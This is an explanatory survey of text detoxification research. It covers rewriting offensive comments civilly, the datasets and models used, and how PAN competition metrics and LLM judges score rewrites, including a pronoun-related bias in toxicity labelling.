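# Text Detoxification by Instruction Fine-Tuning: Removing Offence While Keeping the Meaning

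## What text detoxification asks a model to do

Text detoxification is the task of rewriting an offensive text to remove the offence while keeping the meaning. Researchers in natural language processing treat it as a form of text style transfer, in which a program changes the manner of a text, such as its formality or politeness, but not its content. The usual motive is moderation, where platforms mostly delete or block abusive comments. *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Melnyk, Nogueira dos Santos and Padhi, 2018) proposed showing readers a civil version instead, or offering one to the writer before the comment is posted. Deletion can lose useful content, since *APPDIA* (Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani, 2022) found that many comments removed by Reddit moderators contributed to the discussion beyond their offensive content.

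*MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024) requires a rewrite to be neutral in style, keep as much of the meaningful content as possible, and be at least as fluent as the input. Sometimes deleting the offensive words is enough, as when "What a f**k is this about?" becomes "What is this about?" in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024). Other sentences need a substitute. *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) pairs "so why would anyone believe this moron?" with a version that ends in "this person". Others need a completely new sentence. For a Spanish comment in *MultiParaDetox* that roughly means "This country is going to s**t", the annotator wrote that things are going very badly in the country.

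In *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) formally define the task as finding a function that takes a sentence *x* and a target style *a*, and returns a fluent sentence *y* that has style *a* and preserves the meaning of *x*. Meeting all three requirements at once is difficult. Copying the input preserves its content but removes no offence, while answering every insult with a random civil comment produces polite, fluent text unrelated to the input. Deleting the offensive words leaves fragments such as "your types of examples are."

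### Vulgar wording, insults and hate speech

Datasets define "toxic" differently. In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) use it only for vulgar or profane wording, whether or not the text attacks anyone. By that definition, "I f*cking love this movie!!" is toxic, although it insults nobody. A personal insult has a target and may contain no swearing. Hate speech attacks people for characteristics such as race, gender or religion, and its wording can be polite.

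A model can usually remove vulgar words without changing what a message means, but an insult or a hateful claim may be the whole message. Logacheva and colleagues give "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" as a sentence that nobody can detoxify without substantially changing its meaning, and they preferred to keep such cases out of their data.

| Dataset | Source | Toxic text | Offence covered |
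|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | Logacheva and colleagues | English comments from Reddit, Twitter and the Jigsaw toxicity data | Swearing and insults that crowd workers could remove without changing the meaning |
| APPDIA | Atwell and colleagues | Comments that Reddit moderators removed | Insults, profanity, hate speech and threats of violence |
| Multilingual ParaDetox | Dementieva and colleagues | Mostly social media posts and comments in nine languages | Vulgar or profane wording, without deep insults or hate |

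The most widely used data largely excludes hate speech. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes ParaDeHate, a set of 8,276 hate-speech pairs meant to help fill this gap. The language model GPT-4o-mini did the work of human annotators in creating the set.

In practice, detoxification datasets do not fully separate offensive wording from hateful meaning. One of the three German sources for the multilingual collection consists of posts that expert annotators had labelled as hate speech, and the German annotators judged only 1,103 of 3,521 candidate sentences possible to detoxify. One German pair that El Attar and colleagues reproduce replaces a racial slur with a neutral word but keeps the rest of the remark, which says that not a single Black person is in sight. Many readers would still find it hostile. A good result on ParaDetox or its multilingual successor is therefore evidence that a model can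 handle swearing and name-calling, but only weak evidence that it can handle hate.

### Rewriting a text and detoxifying a model

Researchers also use "detoxification" for a different task, making a language model less likely to produce toxic text. Models can produce such text even after a harmless prompt. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) presents a method that addresses this during generation. The method estimates how small changes to the numerical representation of the prompt would affect the toxicity of the continuation, then shifts the representation in the direction that lowers toxicity.

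In controlled generation, the model can continue a text in any direction, provided the result is civil and reads well. According to Laugier and colleagues, the major difference between controlled generation and style transfer is that only style transfer has to preserve the content of an input.

The two lines of work are easy to confuse because they share data and tools. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the attention heads (components that govern how a model draws on earlier words) that cause toxic output, and uses ParaDetox as one of its three test sets. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists two sentence-rewriting systems among the methods for detoxifying language models.

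Shao and colleagues' own method combines the two jobs by rewriting the toxic texts in a training corpus and then training models on the result. A prompted model drafts each rewrite, while a second, small model trained on the toxic corpus helps to identify words typical of toxic text so that the procedure can make them less likely to appear in the draft. The researchers sample several drafts at different levels of randomness and keep the one with the highest weighted sum of non-toxicity and similarity to the original. They then fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older language model, on the rewritten corpus and sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt. The probability that at least one was toxic was 0.18, compared with 0.42 for the model without this fine-tuning. The main measure of success here is what GPT2-XL writes after training, whereas text detoxification proper is judged by comparing each rewritten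 sentence with its original.

### Pairs, fine-tuning and prompting

A parallel pair is a toxic sentence and a non-toxic rewrite of it. The effect of training on such pairs is clearest in BART, a model first trained to restore damaged text. When Logacheva and colleagues gave BART toxic sentences without further training, it mostly returned them unchanged, and a toxicity classifier accepted 1% of its outputs as non-toxic. After they trained BART on the ParaDetox pairs, the classifier accepted 89%.

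Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further, here on toxic sentences paired with human rewrites. The model's weights are the many numbers that determine how probable it makes each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During fine-tuning, a program feeds in a toxic sentence, checks how probable the model makes each token of the human rewrite, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the rewrite more probable. After thousands of these adjustments, the model rewrites new sentences in a similar way. Nobody gives it a definition of toxicity, and it picks up the habits of the people who wrote the rewrites. The ParaDetox workers, for example, made few changes per sentence, often corrected typos and punctuation, and sometimes replaced neutral words like "dead" with euphemisms. A variant called LoRA needs fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves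 the original weights fixed.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user writes a request, and the model answers from what it has already learned. A zero-shot prompt contains only the request and the sentence to detoxify, while a few-shot prompt adds several worked examples.

Instruction fine-tuning trains a model on examples written like prompts, each consisting of an instruction, a toxic sentence and the desired rewrite. El Attar and colleagues used the same templates for prompting and fine-tuning. They sent "Detoxify the sentence", followed by a comment, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1-mini as a plain prompt, and put the same instruction before the training sentences for mT5 and Aya-101. The input looks the same in both cases, but training on the pairs changed the weights of mT5 and Aya-101. A fixed instruction gives a model little information about any particular sentence, but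 one that changes with the input can give more. The second template, for example, lists the offensive words found in the comment.

This work uses both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. T5, BART and mT0 are encoder-decoder models. The encoder turns the whole input sentence into an internal representation, and the decoder writes the output from it one token at a time. This design suits translation and rewriting. mT0 is a multilingual relative of T5 with additional training on instructions. Chat models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma have only a decoder, which generates the rewrite by continuing a text that starts with the instruction and the toxic sentence. Their developers train them first on vast amounts of general text and then on following varied requests, so they can attempt a rewrite before training on any pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. They also tend to be much larger. TextDetox,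 a research initiative that publishes data and models for the task, lists a BART detoxifier with 0.1 billion parameters (weights), whereas the Gemma model that now leads the field has 12 billion.

### From unpaired sentences to language models

The first systems had no pairs to learn from. Melnyk and colleagues, who opened the subject in 2018, used two separate collections of sentences from Twitter and Reddit, which a classifier had sorted into offensive and inoffensive. Their encoder-decoder received a sentence and a style label. Since no correct rewrite existed for comparison, they built the training signal out of indirect checks. Given a sentence's own label, the model had to reproduce the sentence. Given the opposite label, it had to produce something that a classifier assigned to the opposite style, and then turn this back into the original. The return journey discourages the model from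 throwing content away. Laugier and colleagues later used the same idea, known as cycle consistency, and wrote it as a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CC} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log p\left(x \mid f(x,\bar{a}),\, a\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is the original sentence, *a* its style, *ā* the opposite style, and *f(x, ā)* the model's rewrite. The loss is low when the model can recover the original from the rewrite.

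The classifier labelled over 99% of the 2018 system's rewrites inoffensive on both sites. But the model replaced swear words with "big" almost everywhere, producing sentences such as "you're big pathetic" and "what big century are you living in?". Melnyk and colleagues also conceded that unsupervised methods of the time worked only where changing or removing a few words solves the problem. Tran, Zhang and Soleymani (2020), in *Towards A Friendly Online Community*, stayed within that limit and built a pipeline that redacts profanity by retrieving, generating and editing text.

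Laugier and colleagues started from T5, which already wrote fluent English, and fine-tuned it on sentences from Civil Comments, a collection of two million comments from news sites. They trained it to turn its rewrites back into the original sentences and to restore sentences in which 15% of the tokens were missing or wrong. Human judges rated 13% of its rewrites successful on civility, fluency and content together, compared with 5 or 6% for the earlier systems. It rewrote "dubya was a moron" as "dubya was a republican", which is fluent and civil but makes a different claim. In a sample of 100 rewrites, 34 contained invented material. Some reversed the writer's opinion, which Laugier and colleagues attributed to the data. Because toxic comments are mostly negative, the model had learned to replace criticism with support as well as rudeness with courtesy.

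They tried collecting pairs from crowd workers, but only 427 of the 2,500 answers contained a usable rewrite, and they judged the approach too expensive.

*Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021) introduced two methods that became standard baselines. CondBERT finds and masks toxic words, then uses the language model BERT to replace them with inoffensive ones. ParaGeDi rephrases the whole sentence with a paraphrasing model, while a smaller model trained to distinguish toxic from civil style reweights the candidate words at each step. Neither method reliably preserves meaning. Given "your types of examples are idiotic", for example, CondBERT produced a sentence calling the examples "very interesting". *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022), which also works without paired toxic and civil sentences, developed the masking idea further by using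 "expert" and "anti-expert" language models to guide the revision.

*Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021) suggested that a GPT model might need only several hundred hand-written pairs. Two much larger English collections followed in 2022. ParaDetox contains crowdworkers' rewrites of about 12,000 toxic sentences, and APPDIA contains rewrites of about 2,000 Reddit comments by three sociolinguists. Logacheva and colleagues had assessors compare the old and new approaches on 200 test sentences. BART, fine-tuned on ParaDetox, met all three conditions in 76% of cases, compared with 37% for ParaGeDi and 15% for CondBERT. The test sentences came from the same collection as BART's training pairs, which favours BART, but this familiarity alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

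After fine-tuning on APPDIA's pairs, BART and T5 stayed so close to the original comments that a classifier judged only 45% and 51% of their rewrites inoffensive. DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, reached 66% but strayed much further from the original meaning. The classifier was strict, since it passed only 68% of the sociolinguists' rewrites. Even so, fine-tuning on the pairs did not resolve the conflict between removing offence and keeping content.

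Large language models may not need further training for this task. *GPT-DETOX* (Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, 2024) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning it. With a few examples in the prompt, the model outperformed the best earlier models on ParaDetox and performed comparably on APPDIA. Larger models could also help with disguised spellings. *DetoxLLM* (2024) compared outputs for "government su#cc the life out of an economy". The ParaDetox model returned the sentence unchanged, while a LLaMA model wrote that the government "severely impacts the vitality of an economy".

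In *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko prompted an early 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to detoxify text. It reliably removed the offence, but it also removed much of the content and sometimes answered in the wrong language. A much smaller encoder-decoder, fine-tuned on pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, did far better overall in Russian and Ukrainian.

Since then the two approaches have merged. TextDetox has run shared tasks, in which teams compete on common data, for Russian in 2022 and for a growing number of languages in 2024 and 2025. In May 2026 El Attar and colleagues named a 2025 system by Dang and D'Elia as the state of the art. It is a 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 chat model fine-tuned with LoRA.

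## How offence removal and content preservation are measured

A full entry to the 2025 TextDetox competition contained 9,000 rewrites, 600 in each of fifteen languages. Having people rate that many for every team would be slow and expensive, so researchers mostly score rewrites with other models. Style accuracy (STA) measures whether the offence is gone, content similarity (SIM) measures whether the meaning is still there, and fluency (FL) measures whether the result reads naturally. A joint score (J) multiplies the three. All four scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The names have hardly changed since 2022, but the models used to compute the scores have changed several times, so the same J can mean different things in different papers.

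### Style accuracy

STA comes from a toxicity classifier, a model trained on texts that people have labelled toxic or neutral. Logacheva and colleagues trained theirs on the Jigsaw comments and reported the percentage of rewrites that it accepted. The first multilingual TextDetox competition ran in 2024 at PAN, a series of shared tasks on text analysis. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, describe a classifier built on the multilingual model XLM-R, which they fine-tuned on 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral texts per language. Its score for a rewrite *y* is a probability:

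$$\mathrm{STA}(y) = P(\text{neutral} \mid y)$$

The classifier's only input is the rewrite, so "Have a nice day" would pass as a detoxified version of any insult. The classifier also cannot measure improvement over the original. If it wrongly labels the original harmless, an unchanged copy passes, and if it tends to flag the topic itself, a civil rewrite can fail. The strict classifier used for APPDIA rejected about a third of the sociolinguists' own rewrites, which shows how much a score can depend on the choice of classifier.

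### Content similarity

For SIM, most multilingual work uses LaBSE, a model that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar embeddings, even across languages. SIM is the cosine of the angle between the embedding of the toxic sentence *x* and that of the rewrite *y*:

$$\mathrm{SIM}(x,y) = \cos(e_x, e_y) = \frac{e_x \cdot e_y}{\lVert e_x \rVert\, \lVert e_y \rVert}$$

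An unchanged copy of the input scores exactly 1 on SIM. Any edit lowers the score, including the edit that removes the offence, so a good rewrite of a very rude sentence will usually score below one that changes too little. SIM can also be too high, because embeddings represent the whole sentence and changing a single word may move them only slightly, even when the writer's point depends on that word. For example, Laugier and colleagues' model turned "moron" into "republican".

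### Fluency

Researchers have changed the fluency metric (FL) most often. Early English work scored the rewrite alone, using a classifier trained to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. *MultiParaDetox*, by Dementieva and colleagues, used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It computed perplexity for both the original and the rewrite with the multilingual model mGPT, and required the rewrite to be no less fluent than the original. That standard is sensible for social media comments, which often contain errors to begin with. But perplexity also rises with unusual names, slang and rare words, which don't make a sentence ungrammatical.

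PAN 2024 replaced perplexity with ChrF1, which counts the short sequences of characters that a rewrite shares with the human reference. The metric measures similarity to one annotator's wording more than fluency. If the annotator wrote "this person is wrong" and the model writes "he is mistaken", the model loses points even though its sentence is natural. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), which used the same metric, called it a coarse approximation and warned that it may lower the joint score.

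### The joint score

J multiplies the three scores for each sentence and then averages the products over all *n* test sentences:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{STA}(y_i)\cdot \mathrm{SIM}(x_i,y_i)\cdot \mathrm{FL}(y_i)$$

Suppose a system produces three rewrites of the comment "This crappy update broke my damn phone." The scores here are invented.

| Rewrite | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
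|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This update broke my phone." | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| "This crappy update broke my damn phone." | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| "The update has some problems." | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.50 |

J, the average of the per-sentence products, is 0.50. Multiplying the three averages instead gives 0.56, because the unchanged copy in the second row raises the average similarity even though it removes no offence. J multiplies the scores for each sentence before averaging because a detoxified sentence is useful only if it is civil, faithful and fluent at once. The difference is larger for a system that copies half its inputs and answers the other half with unrelated pleasantries. If each rewrite scores 1 on one of STA and SIM and 0 on the other, both averages are 0.5 and their product is 0.25, but J is 0 because no rewrite is both civil and faithful.

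With FL fixed at 1, the gap between the two calculations equals the covariance of STA and SIM, which is −0.06 in the table. A negative covariance means that rewrites that remove the offence tend to lose content. J therefore falls when a system removes the offence in some sentences but preserves the content mainly in others, even if its average STA and SIM are fairly high.

The meaning of J depends on whether the scores are all-or-nothing or graded. In *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023), each of the three scores is either 0 or 1, so J is the share of rewrites that pass every test. The PAN competitions use graded scores, where a rewrite with 0.9 on all three contributes only 0.73, so a J of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the rewrites are good.

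### Human ratings at PAN 2024

The PAN 2024 organisers published an automatic leaderboard but based the final ranking on human ratings, and comparing the two can show where the early metrics were wrong. They drew 100 toxic sentences per language and hired raters through the crowdsourcing platform Toloka. Raters had to pass training and an exam with at least 65% accuracy, and the organisers banned those who answered several pages in a row too quickly.

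For toxicity, raters saw the original and the rewrite in random order and chose the more offensive one. The rewrite scored 1 if they picked the original, 0 if they picked the rewrite and 0.5 if they picked neither. In a second group of questions, raters answered yes or no to whether the two texts meant the same. For fluency, raters judged single sentences as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and a rewrite scored 1 if it did at least as well as its original. The organisers multiplied the three results, as in the automatic J.

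Dementieva and colleagues found large differences between the automatic and human leaderboards. Chinese human references scored 0.201 automatically and 0.925 with raters. The team that raters ranked first overall had come sixth among the teams on the automatic leaderboard. It used a LLaMA-3 model prompted with ten examples, and a fine-tuned mT0 for Amharic. In English, Kimi, a prompted chatbot, scored 0.408 automatically, well behind the leader's 0.602, but raters gave it 0.907, the highest English score and slightly above the human references.

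ChrF1 probably explains much of this. Fine-tuning on annotators' rewrites teaches a model to write the way those annotators write, and ChrF1 rewards that similarity. A prompted model may produce an equally good sentence in other words and score lower. Automatic comparisons from this period are thus biased towards fine-tuned systems, although fine-tuned mT0 models also took second, third and fourth place with the human raters. The organisers also suspected some teams of using the public leaderboard to optimise for the metrics, and one team trained its model with the toxicity classifier itself as a reward.

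### How PAN 2025 scored rewrites

For the next competition, the organisers kept the formula for J but replaced the metrics it combines. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes three metrics that each use the toxic input, the system's rewrite and the human reference.

The toxicity score still uses an XLM-R classifier, newly trained for fifteen languages, but now compares probabilities. A rewrite scores 0 if the classifier rates it more toxic than the input, and 1 if the classifier rates it no more toxic than the human reference. The score therefore depends less on the classifier's absolute judgement. If the classifier assigns a high toxicity probability to every sentence about immigration, for example, it will do the same for the reference, so the rewrite is no longer penalised for its topic.

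SIM became a weighted sum of two cosines. Dang and D'Elia, whose Gemma system came first on the automatic leaderboard, give the weights in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025):

$$\mathrm{SIM}(x,y,r) = 0.4\,\cos(e_x,e_y) + 0.6\,\cos(e_y,e_r)$$

Here *r* is the human reference. The second term is meant to avoid penalising rewrites that had to change the original wording, provided a human annotator made similar changes.

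XCOMET replaced ChrF1 as the measure of fluency. It is a neural model built to grade machine translations, and it takes the source text, the translation and a reference translation as input. In detoxification, the toxic sentence serves as the source text. The organisers used a compressed version, XCOMET-lite, which retains over 95% of the large model's performance with much less computation. XCOMET can score a paraphrase highly even if it shares few characters with the reference. However, its score also depends on whether meaning has been lost or altered, so the fluency score partly measures content. All three factors of J now reward closeness to one person's rewrite.

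### Copies and human references

One of the organisers' baselines returns every toxic sentence unchanged. Its average J over nine languages was 0.126 on the 2024 metrics and nearly four times as high, 0.475, on the 2025 metrics.

In English, the copies scored 0.739 for fluency, 0.892 for similarity and 0.533 for toxicity. The first two scores are unsurprising, since an unedited sentence is about as fluent as its author made it and keeps all its content. The toxicity score is more surprising. The two published rules penalise a rewrite for being more toxic than its input, and a copy is exactly as toxic. Copies scored at least 0.516 for toxicity in all fifteen languages, so the scoring seems to give roughly half marks for a tie, as the human comparison did in 2024. Because all three scores are middling or good, their product is well above zero.

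The copy baseline is a better floor than 0 for judging these scores, especially where systems are weak. In Amharic it scored 0.461, while Dang and D'Elia's system scored 0.446 and prompted GPT-4 scored 0.412. On the six languages without training pairs, the baseline averaged 0.482 and beat one of the competing teams. On the nine languages with training pairs, human references averaged 0.854 and the best system averaged 0.685, a little more than halfway from the baseline to the references.

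The upper end of the scale is just as questionable. When the organisers score the human references, the rewrite *y* and the reference *r* are the same text. The toxicity rule then gives 1 automatically, and the references do have a toxicity score of exactly 1.0 in every language. In the formula for SIM the second cosine becomes 1, which guarantees 0.6 before anyone looks at the original. Writing *c* for the average cosine between the toxic inputs and the references, the two special cases are:

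$$\mathrm{SIM}_{\text{copy}} = 0.4 + 0.6c, \qquad \mathrm{SIM}_{\text{reference}} = 0.4c + 0.6$$

The published English averages are 0.892 for copies and 0.928 for references, and both give *c* = 0.82. The older definition compares a rewrite only with its input, so the human references would have scored 0.82 for similarity under it. XCOMET also compares each reference with itself when the references are scored.

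Dementieva and colleagues remark that no team outperformed the human references on this leaderboard, but the way the metrics work would have made outperforming them very hard. A fair comparison would need a second, independent human rewrite of each test sentence, scored against the first like any other entry.

### The same rewrites under an LLM judge

PAN 2025 had a second leaderboard based on an LLM judge, a language model given the questions that human raters had answered the year before. The organisers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether two texts have the same meaning and another to decide which of two texts is more toxic. They applied both to 100 test sentences per language and kept the XCOMET scores for fluency. Human rewrites lose their built-in advantage on toxicity and content because this judge compares each rewrite with the original and doesn't use the reference.

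The English results for five sets of rewrites show how much the two methods' assessments differ. "Delete" is a baseline that removes every word on a list of obscenities, and o3-mini is an OpenAI model that the organisers prompted but did not train.

| English rewrites | FL (both) | SIM, metrics | SIM, judge | STA, metrics | STA, judge | J, metrics | J, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.885 | 0.928 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.822 | 0.846 |
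| o3-mini, prompted | 0.904 | 0.768 | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.688 | 0.893 |
| mT0, fine-tuned | 0.893 | 0.872 | 0.965 | 0.920 | 0.976 | 0.727 | 0.843 |
| Delete | 0.663 | 0.882 | 0.768 | 0.826 | 0.890 | 0.473 | 0.453 |
| Unchanged copy | 0.739 | 0.892 | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.500 | 0.353 | 0.370 |

Delete scores above every competing team on the embedding similarity metric, while o3-mini scores second from the bottom. The judge instead ranks Delete last and rates o3-mini as keeping the meaning almost every time. The judge's ratings are easier to believe, since cutting words can remove a sentence's point but leave most of its embedding intact, while a free paraphrase can keep the point but change the embedding. The choice of metric also decides whether prompting or fine-tuning looks better in English. The fine-tuned mT0 beats o3-mini by 0.04 on the automatic J but loses to it by 0.05 with the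 judge.

Nine English entries, including o3-mini, scored higher than the human references under the judge. Systems also outscored the references in Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew. Across the nine languages with training pairs, however, the references averaged 0.822 and the best team averaged 0.812.

Outside English, the references lost points mainly on content. Their similarity score fell from 0.930 with the metrics to 0.842 with the judge in Russian, from 0.960 to 0.843 in Ukrainian and from 0.848 to 0.580 in Hebrew. The organisers had told annotators to rephrase toxic passages and delete them only as a last resort, so human rewrites often depart further from the original than a cautious model's do. A judge that answers only "same meaning" or "different meaning" may count such departures as errors. The annotators may also have changed the meaning in some cases. The Hebrew figure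 is the least trustworthy because the judge's training data contained no Hebrew. Scoring above the references with this judge therefore doesn't show that a system writes better rewrites than people do.

### Agreement with human raters

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of these metrics, using ratings from PAN 2024. It compares each metric's scores with the raters' on 20 systems' rewrites of toxic sentences in nine languages, about 16,600 pairs in all. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the rewrites in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Several of the researchers also organised the competitions, so they were partly testing their own designs.

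ChrF1 measured fluency poorly. Its correlation with the raters' scores was close to zero in Arabic, German, Chinese, English and Ukrainian. XCOMET was generally better, but its correlations ranged from weak in German and Hindi to moderate in Amharic and Russian. This contradicts *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, which states that XCOMET correlates almost perfectly with human judgements of fluency.

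For toxicity, the comparison with input and reference agreed with raters better than the old probability in every language except English. For similarity, the plain cosine between input and rewrite agreed with raters best in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi, and the new score, which adds the human reference, agreed less. Protasov and colleagues suggest that raters favour rewrites that stay close to the original wording. They still recommend XCOMET for measuring content because they consider it less sensitive to superficial changes of wording.

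The new J is a clear improvement overall. The 2024 version had the lowest correlation with the combined human score in all nine languages, while the 2025 version had the highest in five. In Chinese, English, Spanish and Ukrainian, a simpler product of XCOMET and the toxicity score did slightly better, which fits the suspicion that XCOMET already measures content and SIM adds little there.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) reports correlations with human ratings on sentiment and detoxification data. They ranged from 0.28 to 0.59 for embedding similarity as a measure of content, and from 0.36 to 0.61 for style classifier accuracy. GPT-2 perplexity had only a limited relation to human ratings of fluency. Correlations of this size are useful for telling a good system from a poor one, but they leave a lot of room for error on any single sentence.

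Language models are not consistently better judges than the metrics. Protasov and colleagues tested six ready-made models, from GPT-4.1-nano to DeepSeek-V3, on held-out outputs from six systems. The weighted embedding similarity beat these models on content in six of the nine languages. On toxicity, the language models generally did better, and the classifier beat them only in Chinese. GPT-4.1-mini did well on toxicity in every language. But on an older Russian dataset with 15 systems and 875 sentences, the same kind of classifier score outperformed the language models. The best method seems to depend on the data as well as the language.

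Training a judge on human ratings improves its agreement with raters. To prepare the PAN 2025 judge, Dementieva and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 12,279 rated pairs. They tested both on another 4,320 pairs, alongside six models without this training. The fine-tuned Llama agreed best with raters on content and toxicity in most languages. The highest correlations in the study were roughly 0.6 for content and 0.7 for toxicity.

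No model predicted fluency well. The ready-made models all had correlations below 0.35 with the raters in every language, and the fine-tuned ones learned to label every sentence fluent. This is partly because 11,295 of the training pairs were labelled "at least as fluent as the original" and only 984 "less fluent". A model that always gives the first label is right for 92% of these pairs, and there is little variation for any metric to predict. Modern systems rarely write ungrammatical sentences, so a poor fluency metric may distort a ranking less than a poor content metric.

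*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) asked people to compare rewrites from two prompts: one pointed the model to the toxic words, and the other left it free to rewrite the sentence. LLM judges reproduced the participants' general preference for free rewriting, but not how that preference varied between parts of the study. *AMEND* (2026) lists known weaknesses of such judges, including favouring longer answers, answers in a certain position and text they generated themselves. Its system has each judge assess a single quality and hides which model wrote the candidate.

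### The word "you"

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) identified a more specific bias, towards labelling comments toxic when they contain second-person words such as "you" or "your". It compared the labels of language models with those of crowd raters on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the rate rose from 6% to 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you".

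Comments with many second-person words might be flagged more often because they are ruder, so Yue and Vance edited only the pronouns. Changing harmless replies from deep in a discussion to the third person lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. In a separate set of harmless replies that contained no "you", changing "they" to "you" raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%. The pronoun itself therefore causes part of the effect.

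All seven language models in the study had the bias. Even when Yue and Vance set each model to flag only as many comments as the raters did, a harmless comment with at least four second-person words was 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as one with none. Deeper replies contain more "you", so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising with depth in a discussion where the raters' labels show it falling slightly. A prompt stating that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made this false trend stronger.

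Adding "you" changed the flag rates of conventional toxicity classifiers much less. Yue and Vance tested seven, including the RoBERTa classifier released with ParaDetox, and the changes ranged from −0.6 to +2.7 percentage points. The problem probably has little effect on STA computed with this type of classifier, though the study did not include the XLM-R models used at PAN.

The risk is greater where an LLM judge supplies STA. Many insults address the reader, and a faithful rewrite of "you're an idiot if you believe this" keeps both pronouns, as in "you're mistaken if you believe this". A judge with this bias would give a higher score to "people who believe this are mistaken", which is no more civil and no longer addresses the reader. A system selected or trained on such scores could learn to avoid direct address altogether. This is an inference, since Yue and Vance did not test detoxified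 rewrites. A judge that compares the rewrite with its original should be less affected, because both texts usually contain "you". The PAN 2025 judge makes this kind of comparison, but it is a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and the chat version of that model had one of the strongest biases in the study, with a ratio of 5.0.

A high correlation with human raters would not rule the problem out. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller can closely match human labels overall and still reverse a trend, because its errors concentrate in one kind of comment. Researchers could check for this in detoxification by having people label civil rewrites with and without "you" and comparing the judge's error rates on the two groups.

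## Why removing offence can cost meaning

A similarity score measures similarity in content as a single number, but a rewrite can keep one part of a message and lose another. These parts include the claim (what the writer asserts, asks or demands), the stance (whether the writer is for or against the subject), the strength of feeling (from mild annoyance to rage) and the addressee (the person or group the writer is speaking to).

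In an example on TextDetox's website, "What the hell are you doing, you absolute idiot? Get out of my sight!" becomes "What are you doing? Please leave." The rewrite keeps the question, the demand and the addressee, but drops the judgement that the person is an idiot. It also loses most of the anger, because the order has become a polite request.

Whether this is a good rewrite depends on which parts of the message count as meaning, and definitions differ. *MultiParaDetox* requires keeping as much of the meaningful content as possible. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* and *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) require keeping only the non-toxic meaning, which a system first has to separate from the toxic meaning. Under this narrower requirement, any civil sentence is an acceptable rewrite of a message whose entire meaning is toxic, because there is nothing to preserve.

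### Expletives and insults

When an expletive only adds emphasis, a faithful rewrite can keep all four parts. Deleting the word preserves the claim, the stance and the addressee but loses some force, so the best rewrites express the emphasis another way. In one Ukrainian pair from *MultiParaDetox*, by Dementieva and colleagues, the writer swears three times while complaining that everyone is infuriating. The annotator's version translates as "I'm so irritated by everyone", where "so" replaces some of the lost emphasis. Swearing can also be friendly. *DETOXIFY-IT*, a collection of 600 Italian pairs by De Ruvo, Muti and colleagues (2025), mentions a tweet that uses obscenities to call somebody a legend, and a civil version would still have to praise that person.

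Some expletives look like filler but express the writer's attitude. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, a nine-language study, Dementieva and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with two worked examples. One detoxifies "damn those young mothers driving their children to daycare through the snow drifts" by deleting only "damn". But "damn" is the main verb here. Without it, the text mentions some mothers driving through snow but no longer shows what the writer thinks of them.

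Many insults contain a criticism that the writer could have expressed civilly, usually of something the target did or got wrong. *DetoxLLM* illustrates its system with a comment about the TSA, the US airport security agency: "Don't defend the TSA. F**kin thieving retards." The system rewrites this as "Don't support the TSA. They are incredibly frustrating and unprofessional." This keeps the writer's opposition and annoyance but drops the accusation of theft. A civil version could have kept that too: "Don't defend the TSA. Its staff steal and don't know what they're doing."

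Sarcasm makes it harder to remove offence without changing the meaning. The other worked example in the GPT-4 prompt is about a man who "would be right at home with all the other knuckleheads" at a certain place. The rewrite says it would have been good if he had gone there and that he would fit in. It reads like a recommendation because it drops "knuckleheads", the only sign of contempt in the original.

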